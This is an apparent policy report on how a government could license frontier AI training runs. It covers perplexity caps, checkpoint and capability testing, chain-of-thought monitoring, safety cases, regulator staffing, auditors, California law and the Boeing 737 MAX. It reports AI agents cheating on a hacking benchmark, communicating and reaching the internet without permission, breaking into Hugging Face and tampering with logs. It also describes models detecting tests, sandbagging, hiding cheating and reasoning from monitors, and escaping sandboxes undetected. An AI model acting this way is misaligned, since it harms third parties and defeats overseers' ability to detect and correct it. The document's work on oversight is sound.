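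To calculate the measure, a developer gives the model text it has not trained on and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability of each correct token)

If the model always gave the correct token a 50 per cent chance, the result would be 0.69. A lower result is better. Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss. OpenAI uses code from its internal codebase as the test text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability of a correct token rose from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 48 per cent for the unreleased model.

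Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers promise not to cross an agreed limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. At the pace METR measured, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and reach 0.68 in four.

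A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on FLOP because it accounts for more efficient algorithms, which lower the loss reached with a given amount of compute. Developers can forecast the loss from small runs and measure it before reinforcement learning begins. The loss also reflects many skills at once, and it stays informative after models get everything right on most other tests.

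Comparing companies is harder because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes its loss per token look lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. A company that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens reports a loss of 1.0 per token, while one that splits it into 1,400 reports 0.71. Using a shared test text and scoring per character would fix this problem. The sharp fall in 2026 is also somewhat doubtful, because OpenAI's test text is a small sample of code and recent models train more on code. But Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that ordinary web text gave similar results for models whose parameters are public.

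### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's pretraining losses on 4 December and called pretraining loss an excellent research tool. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. The figures below come from 机器之心. The index is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, and losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

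| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

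A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A regulator needs an upper bound, because a safe limit must guarantee that a model is no more capable than it looks. Loss tracks capability better in Anthropic's recent models, but not perfectly, since the internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 and still scored worse.

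Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would escape a cap. He fitted the index scores of 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A cap might therefore halve the speed of progress at most, though the estimate of the speed remaining ranges from about a third to three quarters. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading companies, especially if a cap pushed them to focus entirely on later training.

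Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for instance by changing the last part of pretraining or adding a second training objective. Customers do not pay for a low loss. To lower its score on a capability index, however, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie about it. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as you like.

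The remaining objection is that capping pretraining would probably lead companies to apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller models, which could be less safe. Anthropic trains on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a fault in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores. 机器之心 also reports an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training together. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower scores mean less misbehaviour. Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence, and Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the audit. He concedes that stronger pretraining lets models do more without writing down their reasoning, which is the danger OpenAI worries about.

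Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer can get the other three only from a model it has already trained, so they would come too late for a decision about that run but could inform one about the next.

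## Testing a model during and after training

Once a run has started, officials can test the model itself instead of forecasting what it will be able to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that developers typically contain a model during research, test and monitor it when employees begin to use it, and add protections against misuse before releasing it to the public. OpenAI's formal rules have focused more on the last step. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) says that its risk assessments cover models it has released but cover models it uses internally only in some cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, now thinks the earlier steps need more attention. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are emerging "during AI development itself".

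### Testing at checkpoints

During a run, engineers regularly save a copy of the model's parameters, called a checkpoint. Testers can load the copy onto other chips and examine it while training continues. A checkpoint from pretraining usually needs a little more training before it will follow instructions. Developers' safety policies typically schedule tests during training, before release and after release, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

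An early OpenAI policy called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time a run's effective compute (FLOP adjusted for better algorithms) doubled. This rule allows a long gap between tests late in a run. A run on 100,000 chips might reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. It would reach half of that around day 15, and the developer could train for another two weeks before the next test was due. Testing every few days would shorten the gap, but while waiting for each test's results, the developer would have to either leave the chips idle or keep training without them.

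Checkpoints from reinforcement learning may be the most informative, because bad behavior can grow during this stage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a review of a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack. As the run went on, the model cheated in elaborate ways more often, and copies of it communicated without permission more often. The training then reinforced some of the cheating. OpenAI found these trends only afterwards, using monitors it had improved with hindsight. Tests at each checkpoint might have revealed them in June, but only if someone had thought to look for them.

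### Testing for dangerous abilities

To test for a dangerous ability, evaluators choose a harm, such as a cyberattack, and break it into tasks that the model can attempt. They want to know the most it could do, so they normally switch off its refusals and give it tools and time. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly or gave it too little computing power. For example, the agents (running copies of a model that can use tools and act on their own) most responsible for the Hugging Face attack were using an extremely large amount of reasoning. A tester on a small budget might have seen nothing unusual. Soaring compute costs and the pace of new models were already making evaluators' work harder in July, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

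The risk that a model will contribute to biological weapons depends largely on what a person can do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

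The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, and tended to get further through the other tasks before failing. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

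This result is reassuring about beginners using the models of mid-2025, but it does not rule out a large effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because more skilled users might get more out of the models and newer biology tools make fewer mistakes.

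The trial also shows how misleading written tests can be. Leading models were already outscoring experts on written questions about laboratory methods, but they helped the beginners in the trial only modestly, if at all. Physical trials are more realistic, but they are too slow for a regulator to wait for a new one before every decision. In this trial, the laboratory work took eight weeks and the results appeared six months later, by which time developers had released stronger models.

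Developers therefore rely mostly on quicker, less direct evidence. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below the higher of the company's two biology thresholds, which concerns novel weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns known kinds of weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement on Mythos but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. That doubt matters especially for a government that licenses training runs, because it must decide about the next model using tests of the current one.

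### Testing what a model is inclined to do

A model that can do harm may have no tendency to do it. To measure that tendency, evaluators put the model in situations where lying, breaking a rule or sabotaging its work would help it reach a goal, and count how often it does so. After the July attack, OpenAI built such a test, which measures how often a model breaks into surrounding computer systems while it attempts hacking problems. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT, so a low score in one setting may not carry over to another.

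Rare behaviour is hard to exclude by testing. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be about 3 in 1,000, because a model with that rate would pass all of them about 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Over a million tasks, such a model would misbehave about 3,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, which is increasingly doubtful.

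OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that notices a test may give the answers its testers hope for. Testers can make this less likely by using realistic data and tools, since small inconsistencies can reveal a test. But a more capable model will probably notice smaller inconsistencies, so testers have to keep making their tests more realistic.

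A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 AISI published the results of an auditing game, an exercise that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. A developer that tests its own models has limited reason to search hard for hidden abilities, because finding one could oblige it to add expensive safeguards.

Cheating can distort scores in the other direction. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat more often than any other publicly available model it had tested, The Decoder reports. The model exploited faults in the software tasks, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide the cheating. METR considered the resulting performance figures close to worthless. The testers at least knew the score was unreliable, but they would have no such warning if a model noticed the test and behaved well.

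### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers use a second model to read this text, called the chain of thought, and to raise an alarm if the first model seems to be planning something forbidden. The method has been valuable because models have often needed to write down their steps to solve hard problems. It stops working if a model can solve them without writing out its reasoning, or can leave out the important parts.

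AISI measured the first of these problems with mathematics. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese technology site's report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The earlier models that AISI tested could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes at most. On the second problem, recent models were better at omitting a topic from their reasoning when AISI told them to, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

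The change seems to follow from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing out their reasoning. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect written reasoning to become a less useful guide as models grow more intelligent.

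A developer can also make a model's written reasoning unreliable by accident. Suppose the developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty also depends on what the model writes in its reasoning. The model might then learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. An outside inspector who saw only the finished model's reasoning could easily conclude that training had made the model more honest.

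Monitors that see only a model's actions provide some protection when its reasoning is uninformative. AISI asked models to try to leave simulated test environments (sandboxes) under such a monitor. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. The version tested had its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64 per cent of all test runs. If refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, about 16 per cent of the runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

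Even with these qualifications, the trend is bad for anyone who hopes to rely on monitoring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) summarizes tests of several such properties and reports that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected when it warned about the problem in May.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A test of dangerous abilities can itself do harm. In its first statement on the Hugging Face attack (21 July 2026), OpenAI said it had been measuring its models' hacking skills on a set of problems called ExploitGym. It had deliberately reduced the models' refusals and left out the filters that protect the public versions. A week later, OpenAI added that the most capable model involved was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

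OpenAI's longer account, from August, traces the trouble to training. On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, although they were supposed to work separately. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. They repaired the affected system, which also erased the agents' messages, and the hacking tests resumed.

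The agents soon found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet, and from 10 July they broke into Hugging Face. Many were stuck on problems that OpenAI's models had never solved. These made up 198 of the 898 ExploitGym problems, but 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed with one another during the attack. Most agents had already got the answers they needed by cheating. But they had read online that the test also checked how a solver had found each answer, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy the check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

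Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had linked it to OpenAI. The company wrote that the intrusion "was driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", according to digit.fyi. Its staff first tried to defend themselves with a leading laboratory's model, but the model's restrictions on cybersecurity work hindered them, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI's own security alarm went off on 19 July. On this account, OpenAI made the connection itself the next day and informed Hugging Face.

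*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the records for METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, and found that the agents had cooperated on a large scale. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), about 1,200 agents found the unauthorised message board and some 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Some objected that the attack was unethical and refused to take part. Testing one agent at a time would not show what hundreds of them do together.

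OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first saw the episode mainly as a security breach. It later concluded that the models had turned to unwanted strategies to solve hard problems. Both descriptions are fair, but they call for different remedies. A stronger sandbox addresses the breach. If training taught the model to cheat when stuck, the developer also has to change the training, or the next model may do the same thing more skillfully.

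Government testers have had similar trouble. When AISI gave agents internet access for a hacking test, the agents took sustained action against real people in a small number of runs. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

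OpenAI has since moved work on its most advanced models into offline environments and had its strongest models attack the barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. It is much better for a developer to find such holes deliberately, but the result also supports the judgement in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that laboratories can no longer guarantee containment.

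### Making a safety case

A regulator has to turn all this evidence into a decision. Many researchers propose that the developer write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so a reviewer can see which evidence supports which claim and what happens if that evidence fails. Aviation and nuclear power already use the method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage AI companies to produce safety cases and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

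The simplest argument is that the model cannot do the harm. If so, its aims do not matter and it needs no safeguards. Tests of dangerous abilities support this argument directly, and for years developers could rely on it for most serious harms. But it stops being true as models improve. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on tests of more than 30 advanced systems, found that models were rivalling or surpassing experts in a growing number of fields. After July 2026, OpenAI could hardly argue that its best models were unable to break into another company's computers. Anthropic can no longer rely on this argument for known biological weapons, though it still can for novel ones.

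The argument also becomes harder to prove as models get stronger, even before it stops holding. Testers can reasonably assume that a weak model tried to pass a test it failed, but with a stronger model they also have to show that it did not recognise the test and hold back.

A developer whose model has a dangerous ability can argue instead that safeguards would stop it from doing harm. The safeguards might be refusals, filters on questions and answers, sandboxes or monitors. Testers can check them by trying to get past them or by having another model try. This argument still depends on the model being unable to get past the safeguards, and AISI's sandbox results suggest that models are improving at that too. The developer must also keep the safeguards switched on. OpenAI had good monitors in July 2026 but was not running them on the tests that went wrong.

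The remaining argument is that the model's aims can be trusted, so it would not do the harm even if it could. This argument would be the most useful for very capable systems because it would not depend on confining them, but tests support it least because of the concealment that Kokotajlo worries about. 80,000 Hours reports that under Plan A, governments would therefore rely mostly on safeguards for years, with independently trained AIs watching one another and teams of people trying to defeat the arrangement. Developers would meanwhile look for better evidence about models' aims.

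OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring developers to document safety in a structured way much earlier than release, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can soon match the rigour of aviation, because unexpected behaviour appears at each new level of ability. AI developers have no theory that predicts a model's behaviour the way well-tested physics predicts the load on a wing.

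### What tests have caught, and what better access would add

Evaluators can point to a case where their work changed what a developer did. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, partly because of early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The tests gave OpenAI enough reason to stop and improve its security before the model was finished, without having to settle whether Astra was dangerous.

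The July attack also supports the evaluators to some extent. When OpenAI ran its current chain-of-thought monitor on the records, it found that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents had written openly about what they were doing, and some had noted that it was probably unauthorised. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's finding may be optimistic, since the company ran the monitor after studying the incident, but it suggests that wider use of existing methods would prevent some accidents.

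Jordan Taylor, who works on oversight at AISI, also describes current oversight as decent in a personal note on LessWrong. When models deliberately do something bad, people can usually catch them, and when researchers plant a hidden goal that the model is aware of, other researchers can usually find it. But Taylor thinks researchers may be playing "on easy-mode", because a goal that arose by accident in training could be harder to find than one that a colleague planted. *Loss of Oversight*, published by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues in May 2026, reports what AISI researchers found when they interviewed 25 experts from companies, government and elsewhere about how oversight might change as models advance.

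Better access would help most with explaining why a model misbehaved. Wijk and his two colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, long enough to reconstruct much of what the agents did and what they wrote about it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym problem, and that they later tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI could redact the investigators' report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

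The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to establish whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the bad behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned remedy addresses the cause. A regulator would need the same information to decide whether a company may use a training method again. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and a developer with enough chips could finish another large run in that time.

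## Building an agency that can make the judgement

METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's records, OpenAI's permission and several experts to work out what happened in July 2026. A government that licensed training runs would have to do comparable work many times a year, usually with a company waiting for the answer. No existing public body is ready to do that, though each of the main ones has some of what it would need.

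### What the agency would need

An agency that lacked any of the following would tend to fail in a recognisable way:

- It needs staff who can read a training plan and see what is wrong with it. Without them, officials would check what they can count, such as chips and FLOP, and accept the company's description of everything else.
- Its pay has to come reasonably close to what the laboratories offer. Otherwise posts stay empty, and reviewers leave for the companies they have been reviewing, perhaps after a year of taking care not to offend them.
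- It needs its own compute. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agency that borrowed the developer's chips might also reveal which tests it was running.
- It needs unreleased models and training logs. The most capable model in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so officials who examined only models awaiting release would not have seen it.
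- It needs secure facilities, because the parameters of a frontier model are worth stealing. Companies that do not trust the agency's security will offer supervised sessions at their own offices instead.
- It needs legal power to demand answers. Nobody may notice that this is missing until a company refuses.
- It needs independence from both the companies and the politicians. The signs of trouble here are indirect, such as reports that come out late or stop coming out.

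### How existing bodies compare

The United States, Britain and the European Union each have a public body that examines advanced models.

| | US centre | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | About €46.5 million set aside when it opened in 2024 |
| Staff | "Tiny", according to the Associated Press | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff |
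| Can it demand a model? | No | No | Yes, if the model is on the European market |

The American centre is the weakest of the three, although most of the leading companies are American. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A new director lasted only days in April 2026. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that the head of the centre's parent institute took over as acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular models, and in August Congress began asking why.

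The centre's independence is now in doubt as well. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, two former officials said the centre's staff had been told to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear politicians will soften findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, but while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check whether anyone has softened its findings.

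CAISSI also draws on private companies for expertise. Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk from a model, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, whose models such a benchmark might test, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025.

The British institute, AISI, is much better staffed and equipped. It has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, and it has attracted good technical staff although it pays less than the private sector. But it has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In September 2026 the White House asked the laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not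 submitted a model (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The White House then reversed course (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), and AISI regained access after 17 days. In 17 days, a cluster of 100,000 chips can complete more than half of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

Members of Parliament want to give the government stronger powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law, including no statutory right to examine models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no adequate controls on training and internal use. It adds that voluntary cooperation does not ensure anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

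People disagree about whether AISI should hold such powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes making AISI independent of ministers but not a regulator, because that role would threaten its reputation as a trusted technical body. Companies may well be franker with testers who cannot punish them. But the September episode shows that access can also depend on a foreign government, which AISI's reputation may do little to sway. One option would be for a separate regulator to demand the model and hand it to AISI for testing.

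The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model through its programming interface or its source code, and appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office is weaker in technical expertise, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with testing for dangers such as weapons and loss of control. Its powers also apply mainly to models on the European market, so they could fail to cover a research prototype that an American company only uses internally.

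None of these bodies decides whether a training run may start. Several proposals before the US Congress would create a regulator with power to block models, but in June 2026 members were still working out how to pay for the existing centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would establish the centre in law and fund it at $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million and removing a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. He then withdrew both amendments, saying that nobody could yet know how much money or how many experts the centre needed.

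### How many reviewers it would take

The number of training runs that would need a full review can only be estimated roughly. If six companies each carry out four runs a year that are large or unusual enough to need one, with a long reinforcement learning run counting as a run, the agency would have 24 to review each year.

Suppose also that each review takes 36 person-months: 2 to study the plan, 8 to follow the run from inside the company, 20 to test checkpoints and the finished model, and 6 to examine the safety case and write a decision. After leave and training, each reviewer has about ten months a year left for reviews. For every two reviewers, the agency employs one other person, such as a lawyer, a security officer or a manager.

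Total staff = runs × person-months per run ÷ 10 × 1.5

The middle case gives 24 × 36 ÷ 10 × 1.5, or about 130 people. The last column of the table is based on an assumed cost of $400,000 per person per year, including overheads.

| Case | Runs a year | Person-months per run | Reviewers | Total staff | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 12 | 14 | 22 | $9 million |
| Middle | 24 | 36 | 86 | 130 | $52 million |
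| High | 60 | 72 | 432 | 648 | $259 million |

In the low case, the agency would review only the main pretraining runs and rely heavily on the developers' own tests. In the high case, it would review every large reinforcement learning run and investigate why models misbehave. METR says such an investigation can take weeks or months for a single incident. All three cases leave out the inspectors who count chips.

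Renting 1,000 AI chips all year at $3 an hour each would add about $26 million, bringing the total for the middle case to $78 million. That is close to AISI's present budget and below the $100 million Obernolte proposed. The American centre's $10 million would just about pay for the staff in the low case and leave almost nothing for chips.

On these assumptions, money is a small obstacle for a rich country. Finding 86 people with the right skills is harder, because such people are scarce and the laboratories want them too. AISI has 100 or more technical staff, so a government can recruit on this scale, but those staff also do research and build tools.

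The agency's workload could be uneven, because competing companies often start and finish runs at about the same time. If half of the 24 runs fell in one quarter, their reviews would take 432 person-months. A reviewer has about 2.5 working months in a quarter, so the agency would need 173 reviewers, twice as many as the yearly average implies. It could employ extra reviewers who would be idle for part of the year, make companies wait, or rush the reviews, though any harm from rushing would not be visible at the time.

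### Licensing private auditors

A government that cannot hire enough reviewers could license private ones. Financial audits work roughly this way, with the law requiring the audit, a professional body setting standards, and a private firm doing the work. The arrangement expands quickly when demand grows, and the reviewers can earn private-sector salaries. But it creates a conflict of interest if a company chooses and pays its own reviewer.

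The United States is about to try a voluntary version. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed that by 31 December 2026 they will hire outside safety auditors, form internal safety monitoring teams and announce timetables for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

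This order is odd because auditors normally check a company against a standard, and these auditors could be in place a month before the standards are, which the companies would write themselves. There is also no deadline for completing an audit, so a contract signed by December 31 will not be evidence that anyone has examined a training run. The plan could still be useful if the auditors get real access and learn how the companies work.

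It is also unclear who the auditors should be. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the laboratories. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. METR says that it takes no money from frontier laboratories and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation finished.

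The field is so small that nearly everyone who understands frontier training has worked with, or is close to, someone at a laboratory. Excluding all of them would leave general contractors such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and omit important questions, such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. A sensible rule might require auditors to declare their ties and bar those with a financial interest, but allow those who have friends in the industry.

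For Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set the requirements for auditors of sensitive systems and that the country's accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, would lower new firms' startup costs. Part of the aim is commercial, since the British government has estimated that the domestic industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Certification would make it harder for companies to pick a lenient but incompetent auditor, though they could still pick the most lenient of the certified firms. A regulator could prevent that by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee charged to all developers.

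### California's rules

California has gone further than the federal government in making disclosure compulsory. SB 53 requires companies to disclose their safety practices but lets them design those practices themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law takes this approach because companies have most of the technical knowledge, and because the evidence they disclose should help lawmakers write better rules later. In the meantime, state bodies are supposed to check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

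SB 53 is weakest on checking, because it requires a company only to describe how it uses outside assessors, not to undergo an outside audit. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, far less than a frontier training run costs. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models. The pool of experts is also small. For example, of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has gone to the state emergency office that receives the incident reports.

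AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would bring SB 53 closer to an audit regime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". These evaluators would work inside a company instead of visiting it. The bill would also cover more models, create a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz strongly supports it and expects something similar to pass, but he wants legislators to fix some technical problems first.

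An evaluator who works in a company's building every day is much harder to mislead than one who visits once a month, and is more likely to notice when a project changes direction. But evaluators who share offices with the company's engineers for a year may come to see things as the engineers do. How well embedding works will depend heavily on who appoints the evaluators, who pays them, and where they expect to work next.

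### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation shows how an experienced regulator can come to depend on the company it regulates. This is an example of regulatory capture, the economists' term for an agency gradually starting to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. It happens even without corruption when the company knows more than the agency and its employees do some of the agency's work.

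The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers appoint some of their own employees to examine designs on its behalf. These employees stay on the company's payroll and answer to its managers. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this system, and an FAA office of roughly 45 oversaw them. The FAA divided its approval of the 737 MAX into 87 certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of them to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

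The fatal flaw was in MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It originally needed two separate signals to activate and could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped one of the signals, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Some of the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training requirements told the inspector general that they had not known.

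In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Pilots were usually assumed to respond within four seconds. A House of Representatives committee found that some of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about the test and did not report it to the agency.

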